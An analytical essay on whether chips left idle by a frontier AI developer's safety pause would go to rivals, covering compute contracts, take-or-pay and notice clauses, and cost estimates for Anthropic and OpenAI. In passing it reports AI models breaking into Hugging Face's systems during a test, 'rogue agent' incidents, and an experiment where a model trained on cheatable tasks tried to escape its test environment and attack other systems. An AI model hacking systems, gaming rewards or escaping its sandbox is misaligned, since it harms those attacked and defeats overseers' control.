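# Whether compute released by a pausing AI developer goes to its rivals

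## Rented compute, safety pauses and the argument that rivals gain

Companies that build the most capable AI models train them on very large numbers of specialised chips, many of which belong to other companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. If Anthropic stopped training there because it judged its next model unsafe, the chips would still be available for SpaceX to use. If SpaceX then used them to train xAI's models, or rented them to OpenAI, the pause would give a competitor the means to go faster.

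Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In a unilateral pause, one developer halts some or all of that work while its competitors continue. The familiar objection is that competitors would catch up with the developer that stops. A further objection concerns compute, or processing power: competitors would also speed up by using the chips that the pause left idle.

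### What the chips do

AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and nearly everything a developer does with it consists of this kind of arithmetic.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large dataset, and software adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. A frontier run can occupy a large, tightly networked cluster for months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, largely by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that earn a reward.

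Research experiments are smaller runs that staff use to test an idea before committing a full training run to it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes large-scale research progress as depending mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a company can run at once and how soon it gets the results.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, brings in developers' revenue. Some of Anthropic's inference is also AI development, because by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. Outsiders cannot easily tell which inference is AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulating the speed of AI progress, notes that auditors would need to work out in which interactions an AI is automating AI research.

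Many chips can do all three jobs, although pretraining demands the most from the network between them. The chips from a cancelled training run therefore need not sit idle.

### Why developers rent, and on what terms

The most obvious reason to rent compute is cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. A company in that position could not buy the machines outright, but it can pay rent over several years from revenue it expects to earn. Renting also shifts some risk to the owner. GPUs depreciate over an estimated six years, according to The Information, and a developer with a shorter contract does not need to worry about what they are worth at the end.

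Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has its power and permits, and credits Anthropic with spreading its needs across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity. Google and SpaceX also train frontier models, so Anthropic rents from two of its rivals. Developers that run mainly on their own data centres, as Google does, face a different problem when they pause, because no outside provider is waiting to rent the unused capacity to someone else.

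How easily a provider can pass chips on depends first on how the customer holds them. With on-demand capacity, the customer pays by the hour or second and can stop at any time, and the chips then return to a common pool. Reserved capacity is set aside for one customer for an agreed term, often under a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the machines. Dedicated capacity is a form of reserved capacity in which a single tenant has a whole cluster, hall or campus, which the owner may have built for that tenant. One example is a twenty-year lease at a Kentucky campus belonging to the data-centre company TeraWulf, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counts among Anthropic's obligations.

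A developer that stops using on-demand chips gives them up at once, but it keeps reserved and dedicated chips until the contract ends or its terms change. Released capacity is reserved capacity that a pausing developer no longer uses and that someone else may use. Re-letting means supplying that capacity to another customer.

### Three kinds of pause

The narrowest kind of pause stops one training run. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter asked whether Anthropic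 had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and compute on post-training them, which a delay to pretraining alone would allow.

The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much such a delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities if other research carried on. The model he used gave a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate rests on one group's model of AI progress, but the number is small simply because most of the work and most of the computing continue.

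A wider pause stops all frontier development, including large training runs, the experiments that prepare for later ones, and the inference that a company's own AI agents use for capabilities research. Customers notice nothing at first. Definitions of a pause vary. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for what developers should do when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, asks them to halt only "certain research and development activities". *We’re Not Ready*, an essay on what a full pause would involve, also includes algorithmic research and the manufacture of chips suited to large training runs.

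The pauses of summer 2026 fell between these two kinds. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic then disclosed a several-week halt in training unreleased models after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The widest pause covers deployment as well as development. Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pausing both if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Such a pause also ends inference for customers, which cuts off the income that pays for the chips.

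| Kind of pause | Frontier training | Capabilities experiments | Inference for the developer's own capabilities research | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | That run stops | Continue | Continues | Continues |
| All frontier development | Stops | Stop | Stops | Continues |
| Development and deployment | Stops | Stop | Stops | Stops |

Safety research needs compute as well, and could continue under any of the three.

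### Where developers stand on pausing alone

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone when version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had materialised. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the public case for others to act too was weak.

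Version 3.0 keeps part of the promise. It commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed if the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor near the frontier can make a strong case for safety and it cannot yet match them. In both situations, the company has less to fear from a reckless rival.

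The June 2026 essay made the same argument in friendlier terms. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. The essay described a pause by one laboratory as "achievable immediately", but said it would mainly change which laboratory was in front. The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identified the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks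 losing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability but specified that this "does not mean halting model training". Under this proposal, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, while limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry and then between governments. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law may stand in the way of a joint pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build.

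The second essay nevertheless announced two steps that Anthropic is taking alone: the six-week delay, and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier-advancing model for research on improving its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). So the company is slowing down slightly on its own but declines to promise more.

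Others think Anthropic should go much further. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a LessWrong post written in reply to the June essay, proposes that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put every resource into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask the other laboratories to join. The post argues that governments took notice when Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in the year, and that a declared pause would put far more pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said, in effect, that they would stop if others did. It also argues that rivals that are behind could not catch up much in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, weakens the case for staying in front by citing Amodei's own concession that a company can still pull its rivals towards better practice from second place.

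Lifland also wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. This advice seems meant more for a country than for a company, and it includes resuming slowly if negotiations fail.

The replies to the LessWrong post were mostly sceptical. One reader said that a company can pause unilaterally only once, and that doing so is unlikely to set off a global pause. Another doubted that a pause over a general worry would carry as much weight as the Mythos decision, which rested on a specific danger that outsiders could understand. A commenter on Amodei's November announcement used rough numbers to explain the company's reasoning. On this account, stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but a 60% chance when a competitor does.

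Most of this dispute would be the same if every chip that Anthropic rents sat idle during a pause, because it is about who leads and who follows whose example. If rivals got the compute instead, that would strengthen the case against pausing, because the competitor in that bet would arrive sooner and everyone would have less time to prepare. It would also weaken the assumption that laggards cannot gain much ground in three months.

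### The argument in four premises

The claim that a pause hands compute to rivals needs four things to be true:

1. The contracts let the capacity pass to someone else.
2. The pausing developer lets it go rather than keeping it for other work.
3. Providers supply it to competing frontier developers, including any that they own.
4. Those rivals then advance faster than they otherwise would.

Either side can cancel SpaceX's Colossus 1 lease with Anthropic on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The premise that a pause releases compute therefore looks secure for a long pause, but a six-week pause would end before the notice period did.

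Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on the kind of pause. A developer that has cancelled one training run can use the chips for research or to serve customers, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has already committed to. A developer that has also withdrawn its products has far fewer uses for the chips and no sales to pay for them.

On the third, Musk has given some evidence of one provider's attitude. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison collected on his blog, Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. He compared the arrangement to launching competitors' satellites, and said SpaceX would supply AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity. A provider with that outlook would presumably consider leasing to another frontier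 developer next. But his remark about Colossus 2 suggests that SpaceX did not badly need the older site for its own models.

The fourth premise may grow stronger with time. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the supply of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. For now, the company also reports a human bottleneck, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. A rival with the same bottleneck would gain less from extra compute.

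Each premise can hold in part, so how much rivals gain is a matter of degree, and the share of idle capacity that reaches them is the product of the fractions at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contracts allow 80% of the idle capacity to move, the developer gives up half of that, and half of what it gives up reaches rivals. Rivals would then receive 20% of the idle capacity. How much faster they advanced would depend on how large that was relative to the capacity they already had.

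## Who controls reserved capacity during a pause

SpaceX's ninety-day clause is unusual among Anthropic's large contracts. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run into the 2030s, and Anthropic cannot leave them just because it no longer needs the chips. Whether a pause frees any compute depends on who must pay under each contract, who may use the chips, and who may let somebody else use them. A customer may owe the full price of chips while its provider runs them for someone else. Or it may hold chips that nobody else can use for as long as it pays, in which case the pause frees no compute for rivals.

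### What each clause does with the chips

A take-or-pay clause covers only payment. What happens to the unused chips depends on whether the customer reserved particular machines or only promised to spend a set amount. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity*, a law firm's guide for customers, warns that many cloud agreements don't guarantee capacity. They require the provider only to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to supply it, and providers often keep broad rights to decide whose work comes first. If a developer with such an agreement stops computing, it leaves more chips in the provider's shared pool and still owes the minimum payment.

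Termination for breach lets one party end the contract when the other has seriously failed to perform and has not fixed, or "cured," the failure. If the provider fails to deliver, the customer may leave, and the provider keeps whatever chips it has. If the customer stops paying, the provider may take the chips back. A developer that pauses but keeps paying is not in breach, because a take-or-pay contract only requires it to pay for the capacity, whether or not it uses it.

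Termination for convenience is a right to end a contract without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. The customer keeps control of the chips until that period ends, and then the provider decides what to do with them. A customer can also let a contract expire, as Anthropic did with some Nvidia H200 chips.

If its contract permits, the customer can choose who uses the chips next by assigning the contract or subletting the chips. If it assigns the contract, another company takes over the chips and the bills. If it sublets, another company runs work on the chips, but the customer still owes the provider the rent.

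Providers can also assign contracts without changing who uses the chips. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that specialises in AI chips, assigned part of its contract with OpenAI to a company it had set up to borrow money, according to a loan document published by Boardroom Alpha. OpenAI's right to use the machines stayed the same. But a lender that relies on OpenAI's payments will probably want a say before CoreWeave releases OpenAI from the contract early.

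A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, such as a natural disaster. A developer that chooses to pause could hardly rely on this clause to stop paying. A government order to pause might be different, depending on whom it addressed.

### Three contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel at will

Anthropic described its financial obligations in the prospectus for its share sale, which had reached *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by 17 November. They total $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion, or about 8%, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Most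 of the total is therefore for computing that nobody can use yet, and if Anthropic paused in 2027, a rival could not take over chips that Anthropic's suppliers had not yet installed.

Anthropic has committed to pay the three largest cloud companies at least $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion to Google from April 2026 to July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon from May 2026 to April 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft from November 2026 to mid-2033. These commitments are still growing, as Google's minimum was $114.5 billion only a week earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

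Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls below the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to adjustments and exceptions.

The cost of a pause under these terms depends on how often Google and Anthropic settle accounts, which the public descriptions leave out. The minimum Anthropic must spend with Google averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract. Suppose Anthropic normally spends exactly that, and a pause halves its use for six months, so it uses $4.1 billion less computing. If they settle every year, Anthropic pays the $4.1 billion anyway and gets nothing for it. If they settle only when the contract ends in 2033,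 Anthropic has years to spend that money on later computing. The pause then costs it little, and it has less reason to find someone to take over the idle chips.

Microsoft's contract gives Anthropic an additional right to cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, although it is unclear from public descriptions whether a block must be late first. The contract began in November 2026, and Microsoft had told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was behind schedule, so a fair amount of Anthropic's capacity may still be undelivered in early 2027. If Anthropic cancelled it, Microsoft could give the chips directly to another customer as soon as they arrived.

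*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports $213.8 billion in Anthropic commitments that someone may still terminate, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or premises. For example, about $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion before October 2027, so ending these commitments would release almost no working chips in the first half of 2027, but it could affect who gets chips in 2028. Anthropic also leases data-centre space early and waits to order the chips to fill it until it is surer of its needs. During a pause it could order fewer chips, and the manufacturer could sell the rest to others.

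### SpaceX can take its chips back

SpaceX's first description of its agreements with Anthropic, in May 2026, had the 90-day notice clause applying from the start. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the SpaceX prospectus passage that Willison copied onto his blog. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported that an amended version allowed notice only after the first three months.

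Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded the agreements and pushed back the earliest date on which either can cancel. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. The 90-day clause applies to each after that. Anthropic could therefore spend less than $120.5 billion, whereas the figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums.

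The clause also benefits SpaceX. In May Musk called the arrangement "a 180 day lease" with 90 days' notice on either side after that, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes him as saying "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back". Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can give notice whether or not Anthropic is pausing, so Anthropic could not keep these chips from xAI by continuing to pay for them. A pause that left the chips idle would give SpaceX an obvious reason to give notice.

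SpaceX's lawyers also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. In the letter, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), they were arguing that SpaceX need not publish the contracts because its business did not substantially depend on them. SpaceX thus had a motive to make finding a new customer sound easy. Its right to redeploy the capacity is not in doubt, though, and it wrote that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

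SpaceX appears to offer these terms routinely. Google agreed in June to pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, and either company may end that contract on 90 days' notice after December 2026.

Outsiders might not learn of a cancellation promptly. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that SpaceX would have to disclose any material change to the Anthropic agreements. The monthly fee then more than doubled, but this became public only through Anthropic's prospectus in October. SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since its own prospectus.

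### Idle chips that the customer has paid for

Under the long contracts, it is unclear what a provider may do with chips that the customer pays for but leaves switched off. Public descriptions of Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft include the minimum spending, but not whether Anthropic has exclusive use of particular machines, or whether it would get any of the proceeds if a provider rented them to someone else.

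The comparable terms of OpenAI's large deals with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon do not appear to be public either. But CoreWeave has filed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI at the SEC, with some passages redacted. The agreement defines reserved instances as "the exclusive use" of a specified amount and type of computing equipment. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's access only on listed grounds, such as a court injunction, agreed maintenance or force majeure, and leaving the machines idle is not one of them. Unless a redacted passage changes this, CoreWeave cannot give OpenAI's reserved machines to another customer merely because OpenAI has stopped using them.

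OpenAI may use the service only for its own business and that of its affiliates, which includes serving its own customers. It may not rent, lease or resell any part of the service to a third party "unless mutually agreed", and it may not transfer its rights except where the agreement expressly allows. So each company needs the other's consent before a third party can use the chips. If OpenAI paused and wanted to be sure that no rival gained, it could keep paying for the service and refuse consent.

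CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta contains the same definition of reserved instances, and Meta too needs CoreWeave's written approval to rent them out. CoreWeave has more discretion to suspend Meta's access, since it may do so at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance or to protect its network, but idleness is not a ground for suspension. The two contracts show that large AI customers have obtained exclusive use of reserved capacity. Because both come from one provider, they cannot establish what Google or Amazon agreed to, and those two companies run vast pools of shared machines as well as dedicated ones.

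If Anthropic has exclusive use of its Google chips, Google would have to leave them idle or get Anthropic's permission to use them. If Anthropic has only promised to spend a minimum amount, Google could train its own Gemini models on the chips while collecting the shortfall payment from Anthropic. That would be the worst outcome for a developer that pauses for safety, since it would be paying for chips that a rival was using for training.

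A customer that pays its minimum would need a specific clause to claim any share of what the supplier earns by reletting the capacity, because it has not broken the contract. When a customer does break a contract, the supplier is generally expected under US law to limit its losses, for instance by finding another customer, and to claim only the remainder. If reletting requires both parties' consent, the customer can make its consent conditional on a credit for the proceeds.

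Even if neither Anthropic nor its provider can cancel a contract alone, they can agree to change it, and both may well gain from doing so. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If that gap persists, a provider could take back chips that Anthropic rents under a multi-year contract, rent them out at the higher short-term price, and earn more even after forgiving part of Anthropic's bill.

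Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that Nvidia must buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. This is CoreWeave's one recorded arrangement for surplus chips, and it gives the customer nothing. It presumably covers only capacity that CoreWeave has failed to sell, since otherwise a customer with exclusive use would lose its machines to Nvidia whenever it left them idle.

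A compulsory pause could shift the cost of reserved capacity from OpenAI to CoreWeave. Under their agreement, CoreWeave may suspend service for as long as a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave requires it. OpenAI then stops paying for the suspended service, unless its own breach of the agreement was the sole cause. CoreWeave must also use its best efforts to resume service quickly, so it would struggle to promise the machines to anyone else for long. If the regulator ordered OpenAI to stop training but required nothing of CoreWeave, this clause would not apply, and OpenAI would be in much the same position as if it had paused by choice.

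### A six-month pause from January 2027

Suppose Anthropic stops all its computing on 1 January 2027, resumes on 1 July, gives SpaceX notice as early as it can, and gets no concessions from its other suppliers. This is more extreme than any likely pause, but it shows the most compute a pause would release under the contracts.

Cape Fear Advisors puts the earliest exits from the SpaceX agreements at early April and the end of May. Those dates assume the initial periods end at the beginning of January and March. If the periods end on the last day of those months, the notice runs out on 1 May and 29 June. For the other three suppliers, the table spreads the minimum evenly over the contract, following Sean's arithmetic.

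| Contract | When the chips can go back | Cost for January to June 2027 | What stays tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, notice from January | Between 1 April and 1 May | Part of the $3.1 billion a month for both agreements, until exit | All of it for the first three or four months |
| SpaceX, notice from March | Between 30 May and 29 June | The rest of the $3.1 billion a month, until exit | All of it for five to six months |
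| Google | July 2033, unless Google breaches | About $8.3 billion | Everything within the minimum |
| Amazon | April 2036, unless Amazon breaches | About $5.5 billion | Everything within the minimum |
| Microsoft | Mid-2033, unless Microsoft breaches; undelivered blocks may go sooner | About $3.4 billion | Whatever Microsoft has delivered |

Anthropic would owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion for January to March whatever it did. The rest depends on the relative size of the two agreements, which the companies have not disclosed. If they are equally large, Anthropic would pay between $12.4 billion and $15.5 billion in total over the six months, and SpaceX would regain between a sixth and a third of the capacity Anthropic had expected to use in that period.

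SpaceX supplies about half of the capacity in the table by cost, at $18.6 billion over six months at the full rate, against $17.1 billion for the other three together. So about 9% to 17% of the total would be freed without anyone else's consent. The estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. SpaceX's share of the chips is probably smaller than its share of the money, if its capacity is part of the short-term compute that costs Anthropic more. But Anthropic's long-term payments rise from year to year, so spreading them evenly probably overstates what it will owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft in early 2027. Even with these errors, the contracts would keep most of the capacity reserved for the whole pause, unless a supplier has the right to use machines that Anthropic leaves idle.

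A longer pause of twelve months would change the result considerably for SpaceX, but not at all for Google or Amazon. On the same assumptions, SpaceX would regain 58% to 67% of its capacity, or 30% to 35% of the total.

Anthropic could afford to keep these contracts for six months. It had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, and the bills in the table come to less than $36 billion. But most of its customers have not made similar commitments. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a long pause drove them away and Anthropic eventually missed its payments, its suppliers could terminate the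 contracts for breach and take back the idle chips.

In a narrower pause, Anthropic would still need some of its compute and could choose which chips to leave idle. Giving up SpaceX's chips would be cheapest, since they are the only ones it can stop paying for. To keep compute from rivals, it would do better to move its remaining work onto SpaceX's chips and leave idle any chips at Google or Amazon that it has exclusive rights to. That would cost more and would work only until SpaceX asked for its chips back.

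## What the pausing developer can do with capacity it keeps

A developer that stops training still needs chips to serve customers and run safety research. The number of chips a pause leaves idle depends on how the developer divided its compute beforehand, and frontier developers rarely publish that breakdown.

### How much compute a training pause frees

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used figures from The Information to estimate how Anthropic split its compute spending in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models. It expected $4.5 billion of revenue at a gross margin of 40%, which suggests that running models for customers cost about $2.7 billion. On these figures, about 60% of the compute budget went to research and training and 40% to inference. Halting all frontier development would free less than that 60%, because some of the research is presumably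 safety work. Cancelling a single training run would free even less, but how much is unclear because the figures don't separate large runs from the experiments that prepare for them.

The split has probably changed since. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, for training and inference combined. Revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo. If inference had still cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, it would have come to $10.2 billion, more than the combined total. Inference must therefore now cost less than 60 cents per dollar of revenue, but outsiders do not know how much less. At 40 cents, it would leave 31% of the spending for research and training, and at 20 cents it would leave 66%. A pause in all frontier development might therefore free about a third of Anthropic's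 compute or about two-thirds, depending on the cost of inference.

Anthropic cannot redirect some of the chips that run Claude, because cloud companies control them and use them to sell access to Claude on their own platforms. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting those chips would raise Anthropic's total compute by roughly 25%. If Anthropic withdrew its products, the cloud companies could put those chips to other work at once.

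### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 stopped only some kinds of training. After discovering in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then cleared these workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no start date for the two weeks and mentions no halt to pretraining. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

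The largest planned reinforcement learning run waited longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI delayed the runs partly because of the breach and partly because it had found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help.

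Nothing public suggests that any capacity left OpenAI. The company has not said how many chips the pause left idle, or whether it returned or sublet any. Two weeks would hardly be long enough to find another customer, agree terms and move its work onto the chips. OpenAI also had other uses for compute, since it moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes putting significantly more compute into monitoring models' reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, that monitoring uses roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, but OpenAI did not reveal what share of its total compute that is.

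OpenAI lifted a five-hour usage limit for some subscribers on 13 July and restored it on 25 August, three days before the large run restarted, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*. That would fit a company lending its training chips to customers and then taking them back. But OpenAI lifted the limit before it discovered the breach, so the pause cannot explain why it did so, and OpenAI has not linked the limit to the pause.

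Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks the same summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, and Anthropic did not say what it did with the chips in the meantime.

### Five uses for 50,000 chips

Suppose a longer pause leaves 50,000 chips without work, and the developer rents them out around the clock at $5 an hour each. The rent would come to about $2.2 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had the use of computing power equal to that of at least a million Nvidia H100 chips. If the idle chips were H100s, they would have been at most 5% of that total.

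| What the developer does with the chips | Rent for the year | Income | Chips that rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves customers | $2.2 billion | Perhaps $3.7 billion | None of these, but perhaps others that the developer stops renting |
| Does safety research | $2.2 billion | None | None |
| Leaves them idle | $2.2 billion | None | None, if the contract gives it exclusive use |
| Sublets them to chosen users | $2.2 billion | Up to $2.2 billion at the same price | None of these, but perhaps others that the new users stop renting |
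| Returns them on 90 days' notice | $0.5 billion | None | Up to all 50,000 |

The obvious use for the capacity is serving customers, as long as the developer's products remain on sale. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, it told subscribers that the new capacity would directly benefit them and doubled some of their usage limits, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Two months later it was still rationing its Fable 5 model. Willison (2026) noted that the rationing began because of a shortage of compute. A company in that position could probably put 50,000 more chips to use quickly.

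The $3.7 billion in the table depends on each dollar of inference compute bringing in $1.67 of revenue, as Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply. Extra capacity may earn less because subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay no more when their limits rise, although they may be less likely to leave.

Rivals could still gain indirectly. If Anthropic used its training chips to serve customers, it could let some of its expensive short-term contracts lapse, which would release those chips even if it kept everything it held on long contracts. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to keep renting chips it no longer needed. Competition would have a smaller effect. If Anthropic used its extra capacity to win customers from OpenAI, OpenAI would need fewer chips for inference and could use the freed chips for training, though it would also have less revenue.

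Safety research avoids both problems but may not be able to use as much compute. Some of it does need large models. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that allowed cheating, to see whether learning to cheat would make it misbehave elsewhere. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. But monitoring on OpenAI's terms would use only a small part of the compute that a full development pause frees. If inference takes 40% of a developer's compute and monitoring adds 20% to that, monitoring all inference would use 8% of the original total. To use the rest, the developer would need many more large experiments and enough researchers to design them and interpret the results.

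Some safety work also makes the next model better. For example, Anthropic repaired or removed training tasks that rewarded cheating, which presumably makes models both safer and more useful. A developer could do a lot of this work during a pause and resume with an advantage, so critics could reasonably question how fully it had paused.

If the supplier consents, the developer can sublet its chips, recovering some of the rent and choosing who uses them. It could exclude frontier developers and sublet them to universities or drug companies. But a drug company that takes these chips may stop renting others, which a frontier developer can then rent. Subletting at the market price therefore probably helps rivals more than lending the chips to academics who could not otherwise afford them, though it recovers more of the rent.

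Returning the chips saves the most rent but gives up the most control. The developer may also struggle to get them back when it wants to resume, especially if compute is still scarce. A developer that expects to resume within a few months therefore has a strong reason to keep renting them.

### Paying for chips that do nothing

Anthropic's commitments cost about $35 billion for half a year, and the $131 billion in cash that Mowshowitz reported would cover that nearly four times.

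The comparison leaves out revenue. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $34 billion in six months, almost as much as the payments, but it would also have to pay its staff and any short-term rent. If it withdrew its products, that revenue would stop. If it paused only development, revenue would depend on how long customers stayed with an ageing model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's and calls the resulting third-quarter growth disappointing, but revenue still grew 45% in those three months. A company that stopped improving its models would fall further behind, but this growth suggests its revenue would probably not collapse in the first few months.

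The comparison also leaves out how Anthropic will pay for later years. Its cash covers only about 15% of its total commitments, so it must earn or raise the rest. A pause that investors disliked could make this harder long before the cash ran out.

In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) thought the market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused. Anthropic has since gone public. Its shareholders might well object to paying billions of dollars for chips that nobody is allowed to use, and its lenders might worry about being repaid.

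Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer owes rent whether or not it uses the chips, so leaving them off does not add to the bill. The only new cost is the income it could have earned by subletting them.

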